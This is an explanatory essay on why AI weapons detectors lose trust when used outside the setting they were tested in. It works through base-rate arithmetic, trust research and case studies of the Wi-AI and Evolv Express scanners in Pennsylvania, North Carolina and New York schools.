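# How one visible error in a new setting can cost safety-critical AI its users' trust

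## What validation covers, and who has to trust the system

Safety-critical AI is software whose mistakes can injure someone or leave a danger unnoticed. Examples include the weapons detectors at some schools' doors, the sepsis alarms that hospitals run on patient records, and the software that drives robotaxis. A maker usually tests such a system in one place, with one collection of people and objects, and then sells it into others. Errors turn up there that testing never showed. Some are *obvious errors*, meaning that a person would have judged the case correctly at a glance. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that Hempfield Area High School disabled its detector after it kept mistaking everyday items for guns.

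Research on public attitudes to risk gives some reason to think that a single obvious error can be enough to lose people's trust. The psychologist Paul Slovic found in 1993 that bad news about nuclear energy moved people's trust far more than good news did. He concluded that trust is much easier to destroy than to create, which he called the asymmetry principle. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found the same pattern when they asked 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. People seem to respond to machines in a similar way. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that when people worked with an automated aid that diagnoses faults, its failures had stronger effects than the periods in which it worked.

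A stronger effect doesn't show that one error is enough to lose people's trust. The claim leaves open whose trust matters, and whether losing it means the system is no longer used or only that people think less of it. It also assumes that people can identify a single failure, which is unlikely in the many places where these systems make errors every day.

### The validated setting and the new setting

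*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, takes its definition of validation from an international quality standard. The definition calls for objective evidence that a product meets the requirements of "a specific intended use or application", so evidence about one use validates the product only for that use. NIST adds that accuracy figures should always come with realistic test sets that represent the expected conditions of use, and with details of the test methods.

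The *validated setting* is the place, people, objects and procedures in which somebody measured the system's performance. A *new setting* is a place of use that differs from it in a way that can change the error rates. Many differences don't have this effect. The colour of the lobby walls, for example, should make no difference to a scanner that works by radio waves, though it might to a camera. Three kinds of change can affect the error rates.

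One way a new setting can differ is in its objects or people. A scanner that separates guns from phones and keys at a stadium gate would have to separate them from other things at a school, where most bags hold a laptop, a metal water bottle and a ring binder. If the binder produces a signal like a gun's, more harmless people will set off the scanner.

Another is a change in how common the danger is. If it becomes much rarer, the machine's alerts can go from mostly right to almost entirely wrong, even if the machine responds to any given bag exactly as it did before.

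The last is a change in the procedure around the machine. Testers may send bags through one at a time, with the maker's engineer adjusting the settings, while a school has a thousand teenagers arriving in the twenty minutes before the first bell. Staff may or may not ask people to hold their laptops out in front of them. A reviewer may look at each image before anyone calls the police, or the alert may go straight to an officer. Test results depend on all of these procedures, whether or not the test report lists them.

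### What an alert is worth

A detector can make two kinds of error. A *false alarm* is an alert when the target is absent, and a *miss* is a failure to alert when it is present. *Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that the system flags, so a system with 95% sensitivity misses one real case in twenty. The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags.

Neither rate answers the question a guard has when the light goes red, which is whether this person has a gun. For that the guard needs the *positive predictive value*, the share of alerts that turn out to be real. It depends on the two rates and also on the *base rate*, meaning how common the thing looked for is among all the cases checked:

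positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

The top line is the share of all checks that end in a real alert, and the bottom line is that share plus the share that end in a false alert.

Take an invented school. Each day 2,000 pupils walk through the detector, and on one day in 100 one of them is carrying a gun. Sensitivity is 95% and the false alarm rate is 1%. Over 100 days the detector checks 200,000 pupils, one of them armed, so the base rate is 1 in 200,000, or 0.000005. The other 199,999 checks yield about 2,000 false alarms, roughly 20 a day. The armed pupil yields, on average, 0.95 of a real alert. In the formula:

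(0.95 × 0.000005) / (0.95 × 0.000005 + 0.01 × 0.999995) ≈ 0.000475

About one alert in 2,100 is real. A bench test of the same machine, with the same two rates, might use 200 bags, half of them with a gun hidden inside.

| | School, 100 days | Test bench, 200 bags |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless cases | 199,999 | 100 |
| Cases with a gun | 1 | 100 |
| Expected false alarms | about 2,000 | 1 |
| Expected real alerts | 0.95 | 95 |
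| Positive predictive value | about 0.05% | about 99% |
| Share of all checks judged correctly | about 99% | 97% |

The machine is the same in both columns, but its alerts are nearly always right on the bench and nearly always wrong at the school.

The bottom row shows why a single accuracy figure is of little use to a school. The detector scores slightly higher at the school than on the bench because almost every check there is of a harmless pupil, and it lets 99% of them pass. A detector that never gave an alert would score 99.9995% at the school.

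A bench test of this size also gives little information about the false alarm rate, which will matter most. If the true rate is 1%, a test with 100 harmless bags has a better than one in three chance of producing no false alarms. The maker could honestly report that result, and the school would still get 20 false alarms a day.

Researchers who study warnings have long known about this problem. In *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) worked through the same arithmetic for cars. They showed that collisions are so rare that even an alarm with a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate will mostly go off when no collision is coming. They also noted that drivers dislike false warnings.

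The school could reduce false alarms by raising the detector's *alert threshold*, the level of suspicion at which the system, or the person reviewing its output, raises an alert. If a higher threshold cut the false alarm rate to 0.1% but also lowered sensitivity to 80%, the guards would deal with only two false alarms a day. But the detector would miss one gun in five instead of one in twenty, and still only about one alert in 250 would be real. For half of all alerts to be real at the original sensitivity, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 210,000 harmless pupils.

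Designers tend to set the threshold low because a miss can kill someone. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, describe this as the normal design for systems that look for underwater mines, and note that the resulting false alarms may lower operators' trust. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, call the result the cry-wolf effect, in which people ignore the advice after enough false alarms. A low base rate makes this worse if the designer also insists on few misses.

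Staff are also much more likely to see false alarms than misses. Guards at the invented school see 20 false alarms a day. A miss happens once in 2,000 school days, or about once in eleven years, and may go unnoticed. Almost everything the staff learn about the detector from their own experience is therefore about its false alarms.

### Trust, reliance and disuse

People who stop trusting a system do not always stop using it. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust between people and trust in machines, defines *trust* as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual has something to lose. *Reliance* is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. Relying on a detector means searching the people it flags and waving through the people it doesn't.

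In Lee and See's account, trust guides reliance but doesn't determine it. A guard ordered to search everyone the machine flags will keep searching even after losing all trust in it. Workload, time and self-confidence also affect reliance. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) describes the idea that people compare their trust in an alarm with their confidence in themselves and follow whichever is greater. One study in Lee and See's review fits this idea. When a navigation aid made errors, drivers in a city they knew lost more trust in it than drivers in an unfamiliar one. Guards are similarly familiar with binders in school bags, so they may lose more trust in a system when it makes an error over one.

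People can rely on automation too much or neglect it, and Parasuraman and Riley (1997) gave the field its terms for these errors, *misuse* and *disuse*. In an example from Lee and See, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the automated navigation failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and trace many of them to designers who ignored the base rate when they set the balance between false alarms and misses.

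*Disuse*, then, is ignoring, overriding or switching off a system, but only when it could still help. A guard at the invented school who assumes that the next alert is a false alarm will be right more than 99.9% of the time. Lee and See would call the guard's trust well calibrated, meaning that it matches what the system can do. That doesn't settle whether the guard may skip the search, since the one real alert in 2,100 could justify searching after all of them. But a fall in trust doesn't show that users are irrational, and in a new setting it may be the first accurate assessment of the system that anyone there has made.

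Lee and See distinguish acute failures, which end once somebody repairs the fault, from chronic ones, which persist. Trust declines after an acute failure and then recovers. During a chronic one it keeps declining until operators understand the fault and learn to work around it. False alarms caused by a new setting are chronic in this sense, because the machine isn't broken and no repair will end them. Trust holds up better when faults are predictable. In the studies Lee and See review, a small fault with erratic results harmed trust more than a large constant one, and a guard who knows that binders set off the scanner is better placed than one who has no idea what will.

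This evidence doesn't establish how many errors, or what level of reliability, will make people give up on a system. Lee and See collected estimates of the reliability at which trust starts to drop steeply, which ranged from 90% down to 60%, and concluded that no single level leads to disuse. This is partly because expectations matter. People who expect a machine to be flawless tend to underrate it once it errs, according to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025), so the same error can reduce trust more when the seller has promised more.

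This matters most when a system is new to a setting. It has no record there, so people can base their trust only on what they know of its purpose, usually from the maker's description. Lee and See report that trust with only one such basis is more fragile than trust with several.

### Four parties who can lose trust

The *operator* is the person who receives the system's output and must act on it, such as a guard, a principal or a nurse. Operators see nearly every false alarm, and each one takes up their time and puts them in an awkward position. They can also avoid this more easily than anyone else, by no longer responding. That can become permanent because, as Lee and See point out, people don't use a system they distrust, and without using it they get little new evidence that could change their minds. Distrust is less likely to become permanent when a detector keeps flashing while the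 guard ignores it, because the guard can still see its hits and errors until someone turns it off.

The *buyer* is the institution that pays for the system and decides whether to keep it, such as a school district, hospital, or transit authority. Its officials may never stand next to the machine, and they rely on the sales material, perhaps a summary of alerts, and whatever complaints reach them. A buyer may also keep a system for reasons that have little to do with trust in its alerts, such as a contract with years left or a hope that the sight of a scanner deters people from bringing weapons. So a system can stay in place, and be recorded as a success, after its operators have started ignoring its alerts.

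*The people checked* are the pupils, passengers and patients whose bags, bodies or records the system examines, or, for a robotaxi, the pedestrians and drivers around it. Most had no say in the purchase and cannot switch the system off. A false alarm can mean a search in front of classmates or an encounter with armed police. A pupil's whole experience of the detector may be a single alert, so if one failure is literally enough to lose anyone's trust, it is most likely to be enough for this group.

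Finally, *the public* learns about the system through the news. Lee and See note that reputation and gossip shape the trust of people who have had no direct experience of a system, and gossip can outweigh experience even among those who have. In one experiment they cite, false alarms slowed people's responses to warnings, but a rumour that understated the false alarm rate counteracted the effect.

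Public trust may also be sturdier than the asymmetry principle suggests. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) tested the principle in two surveys, about nuclear power and the food supply, and raised the possibility that trust, once established, survives bad news. Poortinga and Pidgeon found something similar. Respondents with clear views for or against modified food interpreted each event to fit those views, and bad news outweighed good mainly among the undecided. If school scanners are like modified food in this respect, a story about a binder will confirm what opponents already thought, leave supporters about where they were, and sway the parents who had not made up their minds.

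## A Wi-Fi detector that flagged binders and water bottles

In October 2023, three pupils at Hempfield Area High School in western Pennsylvania exchanged two loaded handguns on a bus and in a school bathroom, according to TribLive's *Hempfield Area schools awaiting funding for weapons detector upgrades*. The next year the district bought six walk-through detectors called OpenGate for a little under $111,300 (Maruca, *Hempfield Area to spend $111K for 6 weapons detectors*). In December 2025 it began trying out Wi-AI, a product of the Pittsburgh company CurvePoint that uses Wi-Fi signals to look for weapons inside bags and under clothes as pupils walk past. By November 2026 the school had switched it off because it kept flagging binders, metal water bottles and battery packs.

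### How a gun changes a Wi-Fi signal

A Wi-Fi transmitter sends out a signal whose form the receiver already knows. The signal arrives along many paths at once. Part of it crosses the doorway directly, and part bounces off the floor, the lockers and anyone walking by. The receiver compares what arrived with what the transmitter sent and works out how much each of the signal's many narrow frequencies has weakened and shifted. Engineers call these measurements channel state information. For one frequency f, the measurement is a sum over all the paths:

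H(f) = a₁ · e^(−2πi f τ₁) + a₂ · e^(−2πi f τ₂) + …

Each a is the strength of one path, and each τ is the time the signal takes to travel along it. A gun in a backpack blocks some paths and creates others, so it changes a few terms of the sum. But the receiver measures only the total, which also depends on the walls and every person nearby.

CurvePoint's sensors, called SensePods, sit near the entrances and detect such changes. Cloth, paper and thin plastic let most of a Wi-Fi signal through, while metal reflects nearly all of it, which is why a gun can show up inside a closed bag. The software looks for patterns it was trained to associate with weapons. When it finds one, it can alert staff by text, email or dashboard. According to CBS News' *How AI technology could help Pittsburgh-area schools enhance security*, it can also prompt a surveillance camera to photograph the person.

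A steel water bottle reflects the signal too, so the software has to distinguish it from a gun largely by shape. Wi-Fi signals reveal little detail much smaller than their wavelength, which is about 12 cm in the 2.4 GHz band and 6 cm at 5 GHz. A handgun 20 cm long spans only a few wavelengths, so its grip, barrel and trigger guard blur together. The signal shows only roughly how much metal there is, how long it is and which way it points. A binder's ring mechanism is a steel strip nearly as long as a page, a bottle is a steel cylinder of about the same length, and a battery pack is a compact block containing metal.

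An object's effect on a Wi-Fi signal depends on its orientation as well as its shape and material, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers train AI to detect concealed handguns using Wi-Fi signals*, an article on an experimental Swedish detector. One pistol therefore produces many different patterns as its owner moves, and a model broad enough to recognise all of them is likely to mistake more binders for pistols.

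An older baggage-checking system had a similar difficulty. *A Survey of Commodity WiFi Sensing in 10 Years* (2021) describes a detector that Wang and colleagues built in 2018. It treated any metal or liquid as potentially dangerous, then estimated the metal's shape or the liquid's volume to judge the risk. A full steel water bottle would be suspicious as both metal and liquid, and the detector could clear it only by estimating its dimensions.

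Shorter waves capture more detail, but they don't remove the problem. *mmSense* (2023) presents a detector that uses a small 60 GHz radar, with waves about 5 mm long, at distances of up to three metres. Its developers say that metal detection is challenging when there is plenty of movement, as there is in all practical situations. They designed their model not to flag wallets, belts, keys and mobile phones, but a model for a school would also have to avoid flagging binders and steel bottles.

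The building also matters, because each wall adds terms to the sum that depend on its position and material. So the signals in a new lobby can differ from those in the training data before anyone walks in with an unfamiliar object. Strohmayer (2025), in *WiFi Based Person-Centric Sensing*, lists poor generalisation between settings among the obstacles to practical use. TechSpot reports that Skip Smith, CurvePoint's co-founder and chief executive, blamed Wi-AI's problems on "environmental challenges that affect reliability and consistency". He may have meant differences between buildings, but the phrase could also cover crowded doorways or the binders themselves.

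### Eleven months at Hempfield

CurvePoint installed Wi-AI at five of the high school's doorways in mid-December 2025. Smith told CBS News that week that the current model "operates at a 95% accuracy", with a false positive rate of about 4% in testing so far. *Hempfield Area joins Chartiers Valley in piloting AI weapon detector* (Reese, 2025) gives the same two figures and attributes them to laboratory tests. The school's doorways were thus a new setting for a system validated in the laboratory. Neither report describes the people, bags or weapons in those tests, details NIST wants alongside any accuracy figure.

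Smith did warn that a real school might contain weapons, or ways of hiding them, that the system had not yet been trained on. That warning was about missed weapons, but the errors the school later reported were false alarms. CurvePoint knew that harmless objects could be a problem too. Daniel Castagna, superintendent of Chartiers Valley, the first district to test Wi-AI, told Reese he had watched the model get better at distinguishing a pen or an umbrella from a weapon.

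The plan was to collect data at Hempfield for 30 to 60 days. Smith expected testing across 15 school districts to last until April 2026, after which the districts would sign contracts if the system had met certain performance targets. At 95% accuracy, Wi-AI could have become Hempfield's primary security system, but it missed that target. Smith had given 95% as the model's current performance in December. In November 2026 the superintendent, Mark Holtzman, told the television station WTAE, "It's not near 95%, I could tell you that much," according to TechSpot.

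The district never launched the system full-time and will get its money back. CurvePoint offered its pilot schools free installation, but districts still had to pay an annual fee for the company to monitor and analyse the data. Reese reports that Hempfield's board approved an agreement on 8 December 2025 that set the fee at $60,000 a year for the first three years. The refund is presumably for whatever the district had paid under that agreement, though TechSpot does not give the amount.

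The school now relies on its OpenGate detectors, which it never stopped using. In September 2026 the district bought five more for its elementary schools with $121,000 from a federal grant, according to WPXI's *Hempfield Area School District is adding weapons detection systems* (2026).

OpenGate has trouble with school supplies as well. Before testing it in February 2024, the district wrote to parents that pupils would have to take their laptops out of their bags and should bring plastic water bottles instead of metal ones, according to WHJB's *Hempfield School District to Test New Weapons Detection System at High School* (2024). So the district already knew that a metal bottle could set off a detector, and had dealt with it by changing what pupils carried. Much of Wi-AI's appeal was that it would need no such procedure. Jamie Schmidt, the district's director of innovation, told Reese that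 it "really doesn't put any more work on our staff". But if pupils walk in with their bags closed and their bottles inside, the software alone has to distinguish weapons from school supplies.

### What "95% accuracy" could mean

The figure could mean at least three things: the system's sensitivity (the share of guns it detects), the share of all scans it judges correctly, or the share of its alerts that are real. In a laboratory, the three can be almost identical. Suppose CurvePoint tested 100 people with guns and 100 without, and the system caught 95 of the guns and flagged four of the unarmed people. Its sensitivity would be 95%, it would have judged 95.5% of all scans correctly, and 96% of its alerts would be real.

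At a school's entrance they are very different. The table shows what each would mean for 1,000 pupils who pass the sensors once a day, the number of arrivals Castagna gave for a typical high school. As at the invented school in the previous section, one pupil brings a gun on one day in 100. A school with 2,000 pupils would have twice as many false alarms in the first two rows.

| If 95% is the … | The system would … | False alarms per 1,000 pupils |
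|---|---|---|
| sensitivity | find 19 guns in 20 | not fixed by the 95%; about 40 a day at Smith's 4% rate |
| share of all scans judged correctly | make 50 errors in 1,000 scans, nearly all on unarmed pupils | about 50 a day |
| share of alerts that are real | raise one false alarm for every 19 guns it finds | about one in 11 years |

Reese said that Wi-AI identified concealed weapons with 95% accuracy and had a 4% false positive rate. The 95% figure best fits sensitivity, the share of real weapons that the system detects. On that reading, the laboratory results already implied about 40 false alarms a day for every 1,000 pupils. Castagna said that pupils arrive within 20 to 25 minutes, so staff would receive a false alert every 30 to 40 seconds during that time. About one alert in 4,200 would be real.

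These numbers apply only if Wi-AI worked as well at the school as in the laboratory. Even then, it would have been very hard to use as the main security system. It would clearly have been practical only if 95% meant the share of alerts that were real, which is impossible with a 4% false alarm rate at a school where guns are rare.

Holtzman didn't say which figure he meant. It was probably not sensitivity, because so few pupils bring guns to school that normal days give almost no evidence about it. If he meant the share of scans judged correctly, the pilot's accuracy was below 95%, and it produced more than 50 false alarms a day per 1,000 pupils. An accuracy of 80%, for example, would mean about 200.

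The true number also depends on what counts as a scan. The district bought its OpenGate machines for random screening, while Wi-AI's sensors scan everyone who uses a doorway. A pupil who passes them four times a day is scanned four times, and each scan could raise a false alarm.

### A test site or a deployment

Smith replied that Hempfield had been a "testing and evaluation site", not an "operational deployment". He added that CurvePoint was not supporting any operational deployments at the time and had no date to announce for one.

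This is a fair description of Hempfield. Local reporters called the district's project a pilot from the start, and the full contract was supposed to depend on the results. But CurvePoint had used the word "deployment" more freely elsewhere. In a March 2026 press release, CurvePoint (2026) announced a "deployment agreement" with the Montoursville Area School District, covering four doors at its high school. In another release, it said that the Williamsport district would begin deployment at two entry points. Either the company had scaled back its plans by November, or by "deployment" it had meant little more than installing the sensors. A parent who read either announcement could reasonably have believed that the school now had a working weapons detector.

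Hempfield's pilot did much of what a pilot should do. It exposed the fault with real pupils and real bags, and because the metal detectors stayed in use, nobody had to rely on Wi-AI to catch a gun. Switching it off was hardly disuse, since the school had no good evidence that it could help.

The district could learn much less about misses from the pilot. Measuring sensitivity would take staged tests with weapons that were not in the system's training data. As of December 2025, CurvePoint had not tested Wi-AI on ghost guns, which people print or assemble themselves, though Smith was confident that it would detect those similar in size and shape to ordinary firearms.

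Other districts approved contracts before the results were in. Stepler (2025), in *Chartiers Valley to deploy AI school safety platform*, reported that Chartiers Valley's board had approved a five-year contract in October 2025. Montoursville's board approved a contract on 10 February 2026, about two months before the testing period was due to end. A pilot protects a buyer only if the buyer can still back out after seeing the results, as Hempfield could.

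Trust in Wi-AI fell at Hempfield after months of errors, and no single false alarm stands out as the cause. In December 2025 Holtzman had called concealed weapon detection "critical to the future of school safety in our district". The false alarms that followed were obvious, since anyone who opened the bag would have seen a binder or bottle, and they were chronic in Lee and See's sense because they kept recurring. Holtzman, who speaks for the buyer, bluntly criticized the system's accuracy in public, but he also said that Hempfield was open to testing CurvePoint's technology again. Another trial would carry little risk for the district because OpenGate is still at the doors.

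## One scanner in stadiums, schools and the subway

Hempfield learned about Wi-AI's trouble with binders during a trial, when it could still back out. Charlotte-Mecklenburg Schools in North Carolina heard that a different scanner, Evolv Express, had the same problem before receiving any. It went ahead with the purchase and banned binders two years later.

Evolv Technology, a Massachusetts company, sells its Express scanner to stadiums, theme parks, hospitals and schools. The company told Education Week that schools get the same technology as stadiums (Blad, 2023, *Schools Turn to AI to Detect Weapons*). So the scanner stays much the same from place to place, while the people, their bags and the procedures change.

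### How Express senses metal

Express has sensors in pillars on either side of an entrance, and people walk between them without emptying their pockets. The pillars produce a magnetic field that alternates at a low frequency, in the same range as shops' anti-theft gates. When a metal object passes through, the field creates electric currents in it and, if it contains iron, also magnetises it. The object then gives off a weak field of its own, which receivers in the pillars measure.

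Evolv's *Health & Safety* (2021) explains that the software describes each object by its magnetic polarizability tensor. In its simplest form the relation is:

m = M · H

H is the scanner's field at the object, and m is the strength and direction of the magnetism that field induces. M is the tensor, a three-by-three table of numbers that depends on the object's size, shape and material. The table can be reduced to three main values, one for each of three perpendicular axes through the object. A steel ball has three equal values, while a steel rod has one large value along its length and two small ones. Turning the rod changes the signal at the receivers but not the three values. In principle, this makes Express better than a Wi-Fi detector at detecting a gun that could be lying at any angle in a bag.

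The software uses these values to estimate the object's volume and shape, how well it conducts electricity and how easily it magnetises. Evolv trained it on databases of weapons and harmless things such as keys, phones, belts, coins, tablets and laptops. Evolv says the training set contains nearly 50,000 object scans.

Unlike the cameras that some schools use to look for guns in plain view, Express produces only a few numbers per object and no image, so objects with similar amounts of steel in similar shapes can be hard to tell apart. A binder's ring mechanism, for example, is long and narrow like the barrel of a gun. Evolv told Blad that some everyday items, including some Chromebooks (a cheap type of laptop), have the "composition and profile of component parts" of weapons. Signals also overlap when a laptop, a binder and a bottle are pressed together in a school bag.

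The strength of an object's response grows roughly with its volume. A phone or a bunch of keys contains much less metal than a pistol, so size alone is often enough to tell them apart. This works well in a stadium, where few people carry laptops, but less well in the many high schools where nearly everyone does. Evolv included laptops among the harmless objects it used in training, and they still set the scanner off, so gaps in the training data can't fully explain the false alarms.

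### What the settings trade away

Each buyer chooses a sensitivity setting, which in 2022 ranged from A, the least sensitive, to F. Moving toward F lowers the alert threshold, so Express flags more weapons and more harmless objects.

Evolv and its customers seldom discuss what the letters mean in practice. Vice's *‘The Least Safe Day’* (2022), an investigation based on almost 2,000 emails from the Charlotte district, revealed an exception. In January 2022 one of Charlotte's purchasing agents interviewed an official in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where schools had used Express since 2019. Spartanburg had started on B and moved up to C. When it tested the scanner with a Glock pistol, one of the most common handguns in the country, it had to raise the setting to D before the alarm sounded.

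Spartanburg stayed on C for ordinary days because of the false alarms. Phones and keys didn't set off the scanner, but laptops did, and ring binders "do hit it a lot". Staff had to search about 25% of pupils by hand, which in a school of 1,000 is 250 searches every morning. If each search takes 30 seconds and all the pupils arrive within 25 minutes, five people must spend that whole time searching. The district had never found a weapon with its scanners, though the official thought they deterred pupils from bringing one.

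IPVM, a security trade publication that has campaigned against Evolv's marketing, describes a similar pattern at other settings in *Why We Believe Evolv Express Is Not Actually Intelligent*. At low settings, according to IPVM, the scanner flags guns and many laptops but misses smaller knives. At high settings it catches more knives but starts to flag phones. This is what one would expect if the software relies heavily on the amount of metal. A small knife may contain no more metal than a phone, in which case no threshold will flag the knife and pass the phone unless the software can also tell them apart by shape or material.

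The National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security tested Evolv's scanner, and Evolv advertised the resulting report as "third party validation". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, later alleged that Evolv had helped to design the test and worked with the centre to remove negative findings from the report, as Ferguson (2024) recounts in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*. Blad describes one finding that Evolv's public version omitted: in 24 walk-throughs the scanner failed to detect knives 42% of the time. With so few trials, the true rate could lie between about 22% and 63%. Even the low end would matter a great deal to a school worried about knives. The testers thought Evolv should inform potential clients, according to BBC's *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives*.

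Evolv says it keeps details secret because they would help people smuggle weapons in. It told Vice that publishing the settings "endangers lives", and most of the administrators who spoke to Blad refused to give their settings or error rates. The argument has some merit, since a pupil who knew that a school used setting C would know that a Glock might get through. But the secrecy also leaves parents, and sometimes the staff at the door, unable to judge how far to trust an alert or the absence of one.

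### Charlotte: binders at the door

In the first four months of the 2021–22 school year, staff in the Charlotte-Mecklenburg school district found 23 guns across 180 campuses with more than 140,000 pupils. The district agreed to pay $4.9 million for four years of scanners at its 21 high schools. WFAE (2022) reported that a spokesman described them as "exactly like the system used at Bank of America Stadium", where the Carolina Panthers play. The machines were the same, but pupils' bags were different from those carried into the stadium.

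Spartanburg's answers reached the chief operations officer, Brian Schultz, and the head of the district's police, Melissa Mangum. Both visited Spartanburg with five principals on 2 February, when the contract was already nearly final. Schultz had already written to Evolv's salesperson for material about the scanner's success elsewhere so that his communications team could prepare its messages.

Ardrey Kell High School first used its scanners on 2 May 2022. That day its principal, Jamie Brooks, wrote to Mangum that they were going off for almost every child. Any bag with several binders or spiral notebooks set them off, and staff then had to search it. Ten people could barely keep up at a single entrance. Brooks said it was probably the school's least safe day, because everyone was at the front doors and nobody was watching the rest of the building. An error rate doesn't measure this effect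 of false alarms, which take guards away from other places where the danger may be.

On the same day, a scanner at another Charlotte school detected a loaded handgun. Mangum cited this in her reply to Brooks as proof that "the system works". It was the only gun the scanners found in the 21 schools that year, while staff found 30 by other means. Brooks and Mangum were both right about the evidence they were looking at, since the scanner could find a gun but its alerts at Ardrey Kell were almost worthless.

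A week later Sean Strain, a school board member, sent the interim superintendent a picture of the queue outside Providence High School and asked whether the district could adjust the scanners to let binders through and still reliably detect guns and knives. Schultz answered that a school needs about two full weeks to get the process working. The district later told Vice that searches at Ardrey Kell had fallen after the first day, but would not say whether staff had lowered the scanners' sensitivity. If they had, the queue would have shortened partly because more weapons could pass, and nobody at the door would have noticed.

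The district certainly changed the procedure around the scanner. On the first day, someone advised Brooks to ask pupils to bring fewer binders. A security consultant thought the easiest fix, though unpopular, was to tell pupils to arrive earlier. The board approved 53 security guards, and the district planned to add more and bought Ardrey Kell another scanner. Staff made videos teaching pupils to hand over umbrellas before walking through and to hold items such as laptops in their outstretched arms, so that a guard could see what had triggered the sensor. In 2024 the district banned ring binders, rolling book bags and backpacks with metal frames (Helms, 2024, *CMS bans 3-ring binders to avoid triggering metal detectors*).

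These steps made the school's entrance a little more like a stadium's. They also moved work from the software to people. Evolv had advertised that visitors would not have to stop or take anything out of their bags, and that buyers would need fewer guards. In Charlotte, pupils sorted their own metal, guards inspected it by eye, and families bought different school supplies. The district called the false alarms a "short-term inconvenience" when Vice asked about them in 2022, two years before the binder ban.

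The workarounds made some sense, though. Once pupils and guards know that binders set off the alarms, they can at least predict the fault, and Lee and See found in their review that people tolerate predictable faults better than erratic ones. Leaving a binder at home is also less unpleasant than being searched every day. Schultz told Blad in 2023 that the process had improved since the rollout.

It is harder to establish whether the scanners made the schools safer. The number of guns found fell from 23 in the first four months of the 2021–22 school year to seven between January and June, but Vice points out that the fall began before the scanners arrived. In the 2022–23 school year, the district had found four guns by April, some through tips from pupils. Atlanta's schools, which also installed Express, confiscated 30 guns in one year and seven in the same part of the next. But their safety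 director told Blad that some pupils had got guns in through windows and side doors that friends opened for them. The lower numbers could mean that fewer pupils brought guns, or that more pupils avoided the scanners.

In July 2022, two months after Brooks's email, Charlotte extended Express to its middle schools for another $9.9 million. The buyer knew about the operators' complaints, since Schultz was at Ardrey Kell on the bad day and saw the problems himself, but other pressures were stronger. On 24 May a gunman had killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and parents wrote to the district begging for scanners in every school. The board's chair told one of them that a body scanner would not have stopped that attack. The standard reply that officials drafted the next day listed the scanners among the district's safety measures but did not mention this. The AI Incident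 Database, a public catalogue of failures, now lists the episode as *Evolv AI Weapons Detection System Allegedly Misrepresents Accuracy*, but Charlotte still had its scanners in 2024.

### Utica: a missed knife

The experience of the school district in Utica, New York, fits better with the idea that one failure is enough to lose users' trust. In 2022 the district spent $3.7 million on Express for its 13 schools. Local radio station WIBX 950 reported in *Utica Schools Will Phase Out New 3 Million Weapons Detector* that the board approved the purchase after the superintendent at the time said the system would stop all weapons from entering.

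On 31 October 2022 a pupil at Thomas R. Proctor High School stabbed another, Ehni Ler Htoo, several times. A source at the school told the BBC that security footage showed the attacker walking in through the scanners. The knife was more than nine inches long according to the BBC, whose report MyJoyOnline reprinted as *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives*, and seven inches according to the FTC. Proctor replaced Express with conventional metal detectors and bag scanners. Pupils now take longer to get in, but administrators told Blad that they are more confident of finding knives.

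The stabbing clearly triggered the removal. The accounts by Blad, the BBC and WIBX 950 all place the decision after it. But it may not have been the first miss the district knew of. Gizmodo reports that staff found three more knives on pupils after the stabbing, all of which had passed through the scanners. *AI Scanner Didn’t Detect a Knife Used in School Attack* places three such misses before the stabbing. Both rely on the BBC, so one has presumably misread the order. Brian Nolan, who had taken over as superintendent, also told Blad that a police officer had walked through a scanner at another Utica school with a service weapon and set off no alarm, but he did not say when.

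Even a good scanner misses some knives, so a single miss is weak evidence against it. But the Utica district's investigation concluded that Express "was not designed to detect knives". Nolan explained that it suited stadiums, where the fear is of a gun and mass casualties, whereas a high school pupil's usual weapon is a knife. After that, the October miss could no longer be put down to bad luck, because the scanner would probably miss the next knife too. The board had also bought the system on a promise that it would catch everything, which a single miss was enough to disprove.

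WOUR's *Proctor Weapons Detector Wasn't Calibrated to Detect Knives* gave another explanation at the time, that the machine was sound but the settings were wrong. The district in effect tested this by turning the settings up after the stabbing. False alarms doubled to 50%, according to the FTC's court filing as described in Gizmodo's *Feds Say Evolv Is Over-Hyping AI Tech in Gun Detectors*, so the rate must have been about 25% before, the same share of pupils that Spartanburg was searching on setting C. A different setting might have caught the knife, but a school that has to search half its pupils has lost most of what it paid for. The calibration problem is therefore the same problem as the scanner's unsuitability for schools.

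Nolan first planned to phase Express out of every Utica school, but in April 2023 the scanners were still in the elementary and middle schools, at the highest setting. One mother called him after a metal lunch box set off the alarm and the search that followed left her young daughter in tears. That single false alarm may have been enough to make the girl distrust the scanners.

News of the stabbing did not put off other buyers either. The public schools of Louisville, Kentucky, were adopting the same scanners when Htoo sued Evolv in November 2023, according to Louisville Public Media's *N.Y. student sues company that makes JCPS’ new weapons detectors* (2023).

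### New York: 2,749 scans underground

Eric Adams, the mayor of New York City, had promoted Evolv since taking office in 2022. The city installed the scanners at a public hospital before trying them in the subway, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*. Adams hoped every turnstile would one day be able to detect whether a passenger had a gun.

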